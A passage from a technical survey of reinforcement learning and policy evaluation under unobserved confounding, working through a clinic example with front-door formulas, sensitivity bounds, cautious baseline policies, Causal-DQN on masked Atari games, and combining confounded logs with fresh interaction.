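However, an ordinary clone that predicts the action from the full history also satisfies this equation. The clone's predictions are right on average for each full history, so they are also right on average across all full histories that share the same older part. In the example, a clone that sees both the index and its older component would set the price at the index minus half of the older component. This rule contains the bias but fits the equation as well as the true rule does.

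The method can therefore find the true rule only if something excludes the clone, such as a restriction to policies that use the current index alone. The guarantee of Shao and colleagues depends on a constant ν, which measures how far a policy can be from the expert's while still nearly satisfying the equation. Their bound on the lost reward contains the term c · ε · ν · T², where T is the number of steps, ε is the remaining error in the equation and c depends on the noise. If the learner can choose the clone, ν is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In their experiments the method came much closer to the expert than clones did, so the networks must have learned a better policy than the clone, but the equation alone doesn't explain why.

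Shao and colleagues also prove that ν grows with k, since older history predicts the present less well. An analyst can measure from the log how well it does, but the value of k is harder to establish. They acknowledge that it generally can't be verified empirically, although independence tests can give indirect evidence. They also note that without their other assumption, that the noise is added to the action, an analyst can at best put upper and lower bounds on the effect.

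### A mediator between treatment and recovery

A mediator can help even when the log has no proxy or instrument. Suppose the treatment affects recovery only by lowering blood pressure, which falls in 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients. Suppose these rates are the same in both health groups, and that a fall in pressure reduces the chance of recovery by 0.2 in each. The treatment then reduces the chance of recovery by (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.1, as in the original clinic.

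The front-door formula combines two effects that the log does reveal:

P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₐ′ P(y | m, a′) · P(a′)

The first factor is the effect of treatment on blood pressure, which health doesn't confound. The inner sum is the effect of blood pressure on recovery. Health confounds this effect only through the doctors' choice of treatment, so the formula compares patients within each treatment group and then averages over the groups. In this clinic, the inner sum is 0.39 when the pressure drops and 0.59 when it doesn't. Treating everyone gives 0.7 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.59 = 0.45, and treating no one gives 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.55.

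An analyst can check from the log that treatment is associated with the mediator, blood pressure, and that each level of blood pressure occurs both with and without treatment. The analyst can't check from the log that treatment affects recovery only through blood pressure. If treatment also raised recovery by 0.15 through another route, its true effect would be +0.05, but the formula would still give −0.10. The analyst also can't rule out that health directly affects blood pressure, and it probably does in frail patients. Liao and colleagues mention an extension by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) that combines mediators with pessimistic offline learning over many steps.

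### Combining datasets that are each incomplete

Sometimes no single log describes the place where the policy will operate. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in hospital 1, where 80% of patients are young. Hospital 1's overall cure rate would be 54%, but the rate would be 39% in a target hospital where only 30% are young. If the target has no records of its own, the age mix could come from hospital 2, which serves similar patients but uses a different version of the drug. The estimate for the target would then combine the cure rates for each age group from hospital 1 with the age mix from hospital 2.

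This is an example of transportability, the study of when causal knowledge from one setting applies in another. Liao and colleagues combine it with the correction for confounding. In their notation, the variable W plays the role of age, and the expected reward of action a in the target, for a patient with recorded features x, is

E*[Y | x, do(a)] = Σ h₁(w, a, x) · P₂(w | x), summed over the values of w

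The method estimates the bridge function h₁ from the first source with instruments, and P₂ is the distribution of W in the second source. If the action affects W, then P₂ is confounded too, and the method uses proxies to correct it. One example is a strain of influenza in a particular region. Data on the same strain from other regions could supply one part of the answer, and data on related strains in the same region the other.

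They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. One test had a single decision and 250 to 16,000 records per source. The other had five decisions, with four states and four actions, and 1,000 to 32,000 episodes per source. The table gives the error in the estimated effects for the first test and the reward lost relative to the best policy for the second. For the incomplete methods, it gives the level at which the error stopped falling.

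| Method | One decision: error in effects | Five decisions: lost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, smallest log | 1.7 | 0.119 |
| Full method, largest log | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Both sources, no instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| Source 1 only, with instruments | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Source 2 only, with instruments | 0.37 | – |
| All data pooled, no correction | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The full method kept improving as the logs grew, but leaving out the instruments or either source produced an error that more data didn't remove. In the second test, the losses of the incomplete methods grew with the number of decisions, while the full method's stayed flat.

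The full method needs a lot of data, however. With the smallest logs, its errors were well above where most of the incomplete methods settled. An analyst with a few hundred records might do better with a biased but less noisy method. Weak instruments increase the amount of data needed. In the bound Liao and colleagues prove for sequences, halving the strength of the instruments quadruples the number of episodes the first source needs for the same guarantee.

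The simulations also satisfy every assumption by construction, so they show what each part of the method contributes when the assumptions hold, but give little evidence of how often they hold in practice. If the target hospital keeps some records of its patients' ages, an analyst can compare them with those of hospital 2. But checking whether the treatment works the same way in the target as in hospital 1 would require outcomes that nobody has recorded yet.

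Liao and colleagues choose the final policy with a pessimistic method. Like other such methods, it accounts for the limited size of the logs, but not for an instrument that affects the outcome directly or a source that differs from the target in an unexpected way.

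## Bounds and cautious policies when the effect cannot be recovered

The clinic's original log has one treatment and one outcome per patient, with no proxy, instrument or mediator. An analyst can't use this log to determine the recovery rate under a new policy, but can rule out some rates and give an interval for those that remain possible. Bareinboim and colleagues call the ends of such an interval causal bounds and credit the basic method to James Robins (1989) and Charles Manski (1990).

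Take the policy of treating everyone. The doctors treated 500 of the thousand patients and 325 of those recovered, which would also have happened if the clinic had treated everybody. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have done with the treatment. At worst none of them would have recovered, and at best all of them would have:

Lowest rate: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.325

Highest rate: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.825

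For treating no one, the 500 untreated patients contribute 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 to the rate. The other half of the patients could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so the interval runs from 0.175 to 0.675. The true rates, 0.45 and 0.55, lie inside their intervals. Narrowing either interval requires a further assumption, because every rate in it is consistent with the logged data.

The two intervals overlap, so the treatment might lower recovery by as much as 35 percentage points or raise it by as much as 65. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the assumption-free interval for the effect is always 100 points wide and includes zero. These bounds can rule out some very large effects, but they can't show that a treatment is better than the alternative.

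### Limiting the influence of the hidden variable

The lowest rate for treating everyone requires doctors with extraordinary foresight, who withheld the treatment only from people it would have failed. A sensitivity parameter excludes worlds like this by limiting how strongly the hidden variable influenced the doctors. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, use a common version called the marginal sensitivity model:

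1/Λ ≤ (odds of action a, given s and u) / (odds of action a, given s) ≤ Λ

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Half of the clinic's patients received the treatment, so the odds in the log are 1. If Λ = 2, the odds were between 1/2 and 2 for every value of the hidden variable, so the doctors treated between a third and two-thirds of each hidden group. But they actually treated 90% of patients in good health (odds of 9) and 10% of the others (odds of 1/9), so the true value of Λ is 9.

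With Λ chosen, the interval for treating everyone takes four steps.

1. If health were known, the analyst could correct the log by giving each treated patient the weight W = P(treated) / P(treated | health). That is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for a patient in good health and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for one in bad health, and the weighted recovery rate is the correct 0.45.
2. Without health, the analyst can still limit the weights. If b is the share of patients who received the treatment, each weight lies between α = b + (1 − b)/Λ and β = b + Λ(1 − b). At Λ = 2 these limits are 0.75 and 1.5.
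3. The weights must average 1 among the treated patients.
4. The lowest possible rate gives the smallest weight to everyone who recovered, which makes 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. The others then need a weight of (1 − 0.4875) / 0.35 = 1.46 to bring the average to 1, and this is within the limit of 1.5. The highest possible rate gives the smallest weight to those who did not recover, which makes 1 − 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.7375.

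The same steps for the untreated patients give 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.2625 and 1 − 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.5125.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou also give a single formula for the lower end, which works for outcomes on any scale. The lower end is α times the average outcome plus (1 − α) times the average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) share of outcomes. At Λ = 2 this share is a third. None of the third of treated patients with the worst outcomes recovered, so the lower end is again 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.4875.

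| Λ | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 1.86 | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4875 to 0.7375 | 0.2625 to 0.5125 |
| 9 (the true value) | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.325 to 0.825 | 0.175 to 0.675 |

The intervals first touch at Λ = 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. With a smaller Λ, the analyst would confidently but wrongly conclude that treating everyone is better, while a larger Λ leaves the ranking undecided.

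In the row for Λ = 2, the interval for treating everyone starts at 0.4875, above the true rate of 0.45. The interval includes the true rate only once Λ reaches 2.6. Setting Λ too low therefore produces an interval that looks cautious but is wrong, and data from more patients would make its endpoints more precise without correcting the error.

### Choosing the limit

Λ can't be determined from the log, because very different values fit it equally well. Analysts often use the recorded variables to judge which values are plausible. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe leaving out a recorded variable such as age or gender, measuring how much this changes the odds of treatment, and asking whether anything unrecorded could have mattered as much.

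In an example from Bruns-Smith and Zhou, smoking has an effective Λ of 1.5, and someone who doubts that any hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking might set Λ to 3. But "twice" could also mean two independent influences, each as strong as smoking, which would give a Λ of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 because effects on odds multiply. In the clinic, the interval for treating everyone starts at 0.47 when Λ is 2.25 and at 0.43 when Λ is 3. The true value is 0.45, so whether the interval contains it depends on which meaning of "twice" is used.

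The comparison also assumes that what doctors leave out of the record is no more important than what they put in. That is doubtful when the missing variable is an impression formed at the bedside, which can be decisive but hard to write down. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend consulting the people who made the decisions. The clinic's doctors could say how often they would treat the most robust and the frailest of several patients whose records look the same. Answers of 90% and 10% would give the right value, although people do not always know how they decide.

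The analyst can instead leave the parameter unset and report the value at which the conclusion fails, which statisticians call the design sensitivity. For the clinic it is 1.86, which means the finding that everyone should get the treatment fails if the doctors' private knowledge could have raised some patients' chance of treatment from 50% to 65%. A doctor can judge that claim, unlike the settings behind delphic uncertainty. Most doctors would probably find a shift of 15 points plausible, in which case the analyst should withdraw the recommendation.

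### When caution favours current practice

Choosing a policy from intervals requires a decision rule. One cautious rule is to pick the policy with the highest guaranteed value. In the clinic, this rule leads to treating everyone at every Λ, even with no limit, because 0.325 is more than 0.175, yet treating everyone is the harmful policy.

Kallus and Zhou instead compare each candidate with a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care, and choose the one with the largest worst-case improvement. Suppose the baseline is to treat no one. At Λ = 2, switching to treating everyone could lower the recovery rate by as much as 0.5125 − 0.4875 = 0.025, so the clinic stays with the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that Λ is large enough to cover the real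 confounding, that every patient has some minimum chance of receiving each treatment, and that the set of candidate policies includes the baseline and is not too flexible.

The history of hormone replacement therapy motivated Kallus and Zhou's work. Observational studies had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, and doctors increasingly prescribed it to healthy women for prevention. But researchers in the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, stopped the hormone arm early because heart disease was more common there. Prescriptions then fell by 80%. Kallus and Zhou built a partly simulated case study from the observational records and the trial. They report that their method could improve on the baseline, whereas ordinary learning from the confounded records did harm.

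*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that, when any rule is allowed, an optimal one under this criterion keeps the baseline decision for every kind of patient whose interval for the treatment's effect contains zero. So with the same log and Λ = 2, a clinic that treats no one and a clinic that treats everyone should both continue as they are. This is risky when the baseline is harmful, as in the hormone story, where the harmful prescriptions were already common practice by the time of the trial.

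Another benchmark is the doctors' own recovery rate, which can be read directly from the log as 50%. Once Λ is above 1.86, neither treating everyone nor treating no one is guaranteed to reach that rate, so a clinic that wants a guarantee should let the doctors keep deciding whom to treat. It would miss the gain of five percentage points from treating no one, but it could not have detected that gain from the log.

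A clinic that dislikes missed gains as much as losses might minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the better of the two treatments. At Λ = 2 the treatment effect lies between −0.025 and +0.475. The clinic would then treat a random 95% of patients, which makes the largest regret about 0.024 whether treatment helps or harms. In the real clinic this policy would be almost as harmful as treating everyone.

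A cautious policy can still depart from current practice where the evidence is strong enough. Suppose doctors treated half of the patients in a recorded subgroup, and 95% of the treated but only 10% of the untreated recovered. The intervals for treating and not treating this subgroup do not overlap until Λ reaches 18. Even at Λ = 9, treating the whole subgroup gives a recovery rate of at least 0.75, while treating none of it gives at most 0.50. A cautious policy would therefore treat everyone in this subgroup and follow current practice for other patients.

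Other refinements are meant to avoid excess caution. Kallus and Zhou offer a version that also limits how far the weights can depart in total from their ordinary values, for settings where hidden reasons affected only a few exceptional patients. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives a formula for the worst-case regret against a baseline, and reports simulations in which its estimator held up better than the 2018 method as confounding grew stronger. Both refinements still require the analyst to choose a limit on how strong the confounding could be.

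### Why the interval widens with each decision

A modest hidden influence can do much more damage when each episode involves several decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the actions have no effect. The episode succeeds if a hidden coin flip U is 1 and fails if U is 0. At each step the behaviour policy chooses between actions 1 and 0, and it chooses action 1 somewhat more often when U = 1.

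Their sensitivity parameter Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden variable U, whereas Λ compares the odds under one value with the average. In the clinic, Γ is 9 / (1/9) = 81. In a much milder case with Γ = 4, the behaviour policy might choose action 1 two-thirds of the time if U = 1 and one-third of the time if U = 0. Each choice of action 1 would then double the odds that U was 1.

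| Decisions per episode | Apparent success of always choosing 1 | Apparent success of always choosing 0 | True success of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

An interval that allows for this possibility has to be wide enough to reach from 0.97 down to 0.50 after only five decisions.

The correction weights show the same growth. To evaluate a policy over a whole episode, an analyst multiplies together one weight for each decision. If each weight lies between 0.75 and 1.5, as in the clinic at Λ = 2, their product lies between 0.24 and 7.6 after five decisions and between 0.06 and 58 after ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that bounds of this kind become uninformative for any realistic limit after more than a handful of decisions.

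Namkoong and colleagues therefore study episodes in which only one known decision is confounded. In their main example, sepsis, doctors may decide whether to give antibiotics on arrival for reasons that nobody records, such as a suspected heart condition. Later decisions may follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

A simple lower bound divides every logged success by Γ. With Γ = 4, it would give 0.65 / 4 = 0.16 for treating everyone in the one-visit clinic, which is lower than the 0.325 that needs no assumption about confounding. The better method asks only about the patients who did not receive the treatment. It fits a pessimistic prediction κ to the treated patients' outcomes, with errors penalised Γ times as heavily when the prediction is too high:

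0.65 × (1 − κ) = 4 × 0.35 × κ

The solution is κ = 0.32, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.48. For longer episodes, the analyst first reweights the outcomes for the later, unconfounded decisions and then runs the same fit.

They tested both bounds on a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, where giving antibiotics at the start was truly better. With data generated at Γ = 5, the better method could rank the two policies correctly up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, while the simple bound failed at 1.75. A second simulator covered two decisions about speech therapy for children with autism. In one version, an adaptive therapy plan was truly worse than the alternative, but ordinary evaluation ranked it higher even at Γ = 2. The new bounds showed that hidden confounding alone could explain this apparent advantage. When the adaptive plan was truly better, the method could confirm this up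 to Γ = 4.2.

Those results depend on confounding affecting only one decision, which the simulators guaranteed. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps, because few logged episodes then matched the policy being evaluated.

### When the confounder is redrawn at every step

The coin in the example stays the same for the whole episode, so each action adds to the evidence about it. Evidence about per-step confounders doesn't accumulate in this way. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) uses this difference to explain why some earlier bounds were far wider than others. If the confounder is independent from step to step, the recorded states form an ordinary MDP under any policy that uses only those states. The analyst doesn't know its transition probabilities but can bound them one step at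 a time.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou do this with a robust Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation gives the value of an action as the expected reward plus the value of the next state. The robust version takes the worst case over the allowed weights:

Q(s, a) = min E[W · (r + V(s′)) | s, a], with α ≤ W ≤ β and an average weight of 1

Here V(s′) is the highest robust value of any action in the next state, or the average over the new policy's actions if the aim is only to evaluate that policy. The learner works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the threshold where the worst share of outcomes begins, applies the closed formula from the clinic example, and fits a regression that predicts the result from the state and action. A correction makes the answer less sensitive to errors in the estimated threshold.

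If the clinic saw each patient ten times and health were redrawn before every visit, then with Λ = 2, treating everyone would produce between 4.875 and 7.375 recoveries per patient. Both this interval and the range of possible outcomes are ten times as wide as for one visit. The interval widens relative to the estimate when one bad step spoils everything after it. If the clinic lost every patient who failed to recover, the chance of reaching the end of five visits, estimated from the log, would be 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.22.

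The bound is exact when there are two actions. With more, it remains valid but may be wider than necessary, because the worst cases for different actions can't always occur together. The assumption of independent confounders implies that the recorded states are Markov, which an analyst can test. If a patient's health persisted between visits, earlier treatments would help predict later recoveries, and this should be visible in a large enough log.

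Bruns-Smith's earlier method adds a second parameter, Δ, which limits how far the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state. Without Δ, the bounds guaranteed that a new policy beat the behaviour policy only up to Γ = 6 (Γ is his name for Λ) in one of four small test environments, and only up to values below 3 in the other three. With Δ = 2, the guarantee in the gridworld environment held for every Γ tested, up to 10. An expert who knows how the system works may find a limit on Δ easier to justify than a limit on how much unrecorded reasons influenced other people's decisions.

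He also compared his lower bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues in a setting where only the first step was confounded. Each method used the true value of its own parameter.

| Environment | Estimate that ignores confounding | Bound of Namkoong and colleagues | Bound for independent confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Discrete MC | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
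| Gridworld | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

The narrower bounds require a stronger assumption, so their narrowness is not a reason to prefer them in general. Bruns-Smith says that assuming independent confounders is unreasonable in many applications, especially in medicine, where the missing variable is often a chronic illness or a patient's social circumstances. His bounds also moved further from the unconfounded value as he extended the horizon from 1 to 200 steps, most of all at Γ = 10.

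*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds the long-run average reward for processes that never end. It uses the ratio of state visits, d(s), from the evaluation method of Bennett and colleagues. The condition that determines d(s) contains the unknown probabilities b(a | s, u), so many ratios may satisfy it within the limit Γ. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest average reward that these ratios imply, and Kallus and Zhou prove that it contains no impossible value. Finding the ends of the interval exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so they use gradient descent to approximate them for all but small problems. In a two-state random walk, the interval contained the true value at Γ = 3, the correct limit, for every set of transition probabilities they tried.

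Their central assumption is that d(s) is the same for every hidden value. They say this allows both confounders redrawn at each step and traits fixed for each person, but the claim about fixed traits does not hold in general. Suppose the hidden trait is good or bad health, the recorded state is whether the patient was treated at the last visit, and the new policy treats a random half. Patients in good health would then be in the "treated" state 50% of the time instead of 90%, a ratio of 0.56. For patients in bad health it would be 50% instead of 10%, a ratio of 5. The guarantee is therefore safe only for confounders redrawn at each step.

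### A worst-case Bellman equation without a limit

Li and colleagues, whose masked game of Pong defeated the standard learners, apply the assumption-free bound at every step. They write r_min for the lowest possible reward and V(s′) for the highest value of any action in state s′. Their causal Bellman optimality equation is

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) · [r_min + γ · min V(s′)]

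All the probabilities and the average reward R(s, a) come directly from the log. The first part of the equation covers the occasions when the demonstrator chose action a, for which the log records what followed. The second part covers all other occasions and assumes that action a would have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst state. With a single decision, the equation gives 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.325 for treating everyone, which is the lower end of the clinic's first interval.

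Li and colleagues prove that the best policy's true value is never below this Q. An agent that follows the highest Q also has a guaranteed minimum return. The guarantee doesn't require Λ, only that the range of rewards is known and that the environment draws the hidden factors afresh at each step. But the agent may still do worse than the demonstrator, and Q may rank the actions incorrectly. In the clinic example, following the highest Q still means treating everyone.

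Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a deep Q-network towards this bound. For each recorded step it updates every action in that state:

- The action that the demonstrator took gets the usual Q-learning target.
- Every other action gets r_min plus the discounted value of the worst state, which the program estimates by sampling states at random and keeping the lowest value.

Bounds of this kind can also help an agent that goes on to practise for itself, for example through reward shaping.

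### Twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden

Li and colleagues created confounding in all twelve games as they had in Pong, by hiding from the learners parts of the screen that the demonstrator could see. They chose these parts by mapping which areas of the screen influenced the demonstrator's decisions. They hid the right half of the ring, the score and the clock in Boxing; the gopher's tunnels in Gopher; and the radar in ChopperCommand. Each learner trained for 1 million steps and then played with the same parts of the screen hidden. The scores are averages over five training runs.

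| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN that practised with the mask | DQN trained on demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| ChopperCommand | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| KungFuMaster | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
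| MsPacman | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Qbert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| RoadRunner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04. The DQN that practised in the masked games averaged 0.13, and the one trained on demonstrations averaged 0.10, or 0.09 with a memory. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, and it often found a strategy that did not need the hidden information. In Pong it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent can't reach it, and in Gopher it waited near the centre and moved only when the animal started digging its way out.

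The gap is large and appears in every game, but it is less clear that correcting for confounding produced it. As the Pong test suggested, the mask alone can make a DQN fail, and Li and colleagues say that a DQN trained on its own play usually starts to improve only after 3 million steps. Training that was too short for an ordinary DQN therefore explains much of why the scores in that column are low.

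Causal-DQN also has an advantage unrelated to hidden variables, because its equation favours actions the demonstrator took often. If the demonstrator takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and both earn an average reward of 1 with a minimum of 0, a single-step calculation values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The agent will usually choose the common action, as a behavioural clone would. This helps when the demonstrator is an expert, and always taking an expert's most common action may even remove some of the expert's occasional mistakes. An ordinary DQN trained only on demonstrations can overrate actions that it has rarely seen and never gets to try. None of the three baselines was a behavioural clone or a pessimistic offline learner such as conservative Q-learning, either of which would share Causal-DQN's advantage.

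The games also violate the theorem's assumption that hidden factors are independent from one step to the next, because a masked opponent in Pong is always close to where it was a moment earlier. The high scores are evidence that the method can work outside its assumptions, at least with expert demonstrations, but the proven minimum doesn't apply to these games. Running all the learners on unmasked screens as well would help separate the two explanations. If Causal-DQN were just as far ahead there, its success would come mainly from staying close to an expert.

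## Combining confounded logs with new interaction

A small amount of new interaction can resolve questions that no amount of logged data could, as long as the new actions do not depend on the hidden variable. In the clinic, this means assigning treatment by coin flip. The two clinics described earlier have logs with the same distribution, but treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.45 in the first and 0.65 in the second. If these were the only possibilities and equally likely at first, assigning about 36 patients by coin flip would typically bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the right clinic.

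Many other possible worlds are also consistent with the log, so a real clinic would need data from more patients. If it ignored the log, it would need about 400 patients, half of them treated, for the true difference of 10 percentage points to be twice the standard error of its estimate. The log is useful if it reduces that number or helps the clinic avoid giving patients bad treatments along the way.

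### Why pooling can be worse than ignoring the log

The simplest way to use the log is to add the new patients to it. Suppose the clinic does this and always picks the option with the better recovery rate so far. The logged rates are 0.65 with treatment and 0.35 without, so it treats the first new patient. As more patients arrive, the treated group's rate falls towards 0.45, but the untreated group's rate stays at 0.35 because no new patients join it, so the clinic keeps treating everyone.

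Coin flips avoid this trap, but pooling still slows the clinic down. With n new patients in each group, the pooled rates are

Treated: (325 + 0.45n) / (500 + n)

Untreated: (175 + 0.55n) / (500 + n)

The untreated rate overtakes the treated rate only when n passes 1,500, which takes 3,000 new patients instead of 400. If the log were ten times as long, it would take 30,000 new patients.

### Ruling out actions with bounds

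A safer approach takes only bounds from the log, using the assumption-free intervals from the previous section. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) applied such bounds to bandits. *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to sequences of decisions.

The upper end of the interval is often the useful one because it can rule out an action. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 80% of their patients and 70% of those did not recover. These patients make up 56% of the total and would still not recover if everyone got drug A, so its recovery rate can't exceed 0.44. If drug B has a true recovery rate of 0.60, giving it to about 40 new patients is enough to put its estimated rate two standard errors above 0.44. The learner can then drop drug A without giving it to any new patients.

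One log can't rule out an action without some fresh data, because its intervals for any two actions always overlap or touch.

Several logs can be more informative than one if different people made the decisions. Suppose two clinics see the same kind of patients. The first treats everyone in good health and 90% of the others, and its log bounds the recovery rate for treating everyone between 0.44 and 0.49. The second treats only 10% of patients in good health and none of the others, and its log bounds the rate for treating no one between 0.51 and 0.56. Both logs are confounded, but together they are enough to establish, before anyone runs a trial, that treating everyone would lead to fewer recoveries than treating no one.

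Azizi and colleagues prove that the width of each action's interval, as a fraction of the possible range, is one minus the share of decisions in which the behaviour policy chose that action. With K actions and one log, the widths add up to K − 1, so a narrow interval for one action means wide intervals for others. Logs from policies that favour different actions remove this trade-off. Some of those policies must be poor, so a hospital with unusual habits may provide more information than a second hospital that follows best practice.

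### Posterior sampling with a truncated prior

Azizi and colleagues' learner uses posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to MDPs. Before each episode, it draws an MDP from its current posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it for the whole episode. It then updates the posterior with the results. The only change from standard posterior sampling is that the prior gives zero probability to any MDP outside the bounds from the log.

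For transitions, with b(a | s) as the share of visits to state s in which the behaviour policy chose a, these bounds are

P(s′ | s, a) · b(a | s) ≤ P(s′ | s, do(a)) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(s′ | s, a)) · b(a | s)

In the one-visit clinic, truncating the prior makes the first decisions worse. With uniform priors between 0 and 1 for both recovery rates, the learner treats the first patient with probability 0.50. With uniform priors over the clinic's two intervals, 0.325 to 0.825 for treating and 0.175 to 0.675 for not treating, that probability rises to 0.76. The bounds are correct, but the midpoint of each interval still reflects the doctors' choices. New results can correct this because the true rates remain possible, whereas the greedy clinic that pooled its data never corrected its error.

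Azizi and colleagues compared truncated and ordinary posterior sampling in three small simulated tasks, with five runs of up to 200 episodes. Truncation reduced cumulative regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy. Most of the benefit came in the first few episodes, when ordinary posterior sampling still gave substantial probability to many wrong MDPs. A second log improved the results considerably.

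The method assumes that the environment redraws the hidden variable at every step. It also needs a finite set of actions, because no useful bounds of this kind exist for a continuous dose.

### One model for both kinds of data

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) allows hidden variables that persist or change with the history. Its example is a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time.

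Suppose this person has watched somebody with normal sight, who always presses the right button. In the log, the door opens every time, whichever button is pressed, so the success rates give no reason to prefer A. But A opened the door on 60% of all occasions and B on the other 40%, so always pressing A would work at least 60% of the time, and always pressing B at least 40%.

These limits make a few new presses more informative. If the colour-blind person presses each button five times, ignores the log and guesses when the results are tied, they will pick A 73% of the time. If they instead use the log to raise any estimate below its limit to that limit, they will pick A 85% of the time. The gain is large partly because the true rates, 60% and 40%, are exactly at the limits.

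Gasse and colleagues get this kind of correction by fitting a single latent-variable model to all the data:

1. They label each episode with i = 0 if it comes from the log and i = 1 if it comes from fresh interaction.
2. They fit a model with a hidden state to both sets of episodes, maximising the sum of log q(episode, i). The hidden state may influence the actions when i = 0, but not when i = 1.
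3. They use the fitted model to predict what follows an action when i = 1, averaging over the hidden state without treating the action as evidence about it.

The environment works the same way in the log and the fresh episodes, so the model must fit both with the same mechanism. In the clinic, a model without confounding fits the log perfectly, but it predicts a recovery rate of 0.65 for fresh patients under treatment, when the actual rate is 0.45.

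Gasse and colleagues prove that their method is correct whether or not the observed person is an expert, and whether or not the analyst knows what that person could see. They also prove that the log improves the method's guarantee in the limit of large samples. While the new data are being collected, every action must have some chance of being taken after every history, which is hard to achieve in long episodes. In a later version, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they report synthetic experiments in which naive use of the log made learning less efficient than ignoring the log, while their method made it more efficient.

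### When the agent can see what the log omits

Sometimes a variable is missing only from the old records. For example, a hospital may have removed diagnoses from its logs for privacy, although a new system will see them. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation in a contextual MDP. The expert acted optimally for each context, and the learner can see the context and interact with the environment. However, the distribution of contexts may have changed since the expert's data were collected.

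Suppose there are two types of patient and two drugs, and each drug cures a different type. The expert always gives the right drug, but the log omits the patient's type and the outcome. If the types are equally common, each drug appears in half the log's entries. A learner that gave every patient the wrong drug would cure nobody, but would produce the same log.

If 70% of patients are type 1 and this share has not changed, the learner can match the drugs to the types, because only the right policy gives drug 1 to 70% of patients. If the share may have changed, this reasoning fails, because the same log could have come from a population with 30% type 1 patients in which drug 1 cures type 2.

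Tennenholtz and colleagues prove three general results about imitation without rewards:

- Without a shift, the learner can narrow the candidates to deterministic policies that reproduce how often each state and action occur together in the log. It can't rule out any of these, because each one is optimal for some reward function.
- With an unknown shift, if the context affects rewards but not transitions, two experts can leave identical data even though one expert's policy is the worst possible under the other's rewards.
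- If the context affects transitions but not rewards, and every context the agent will meet also occurred in the expert's data, any policy that reproduces the log's frequencies is optimal, even after a shift.

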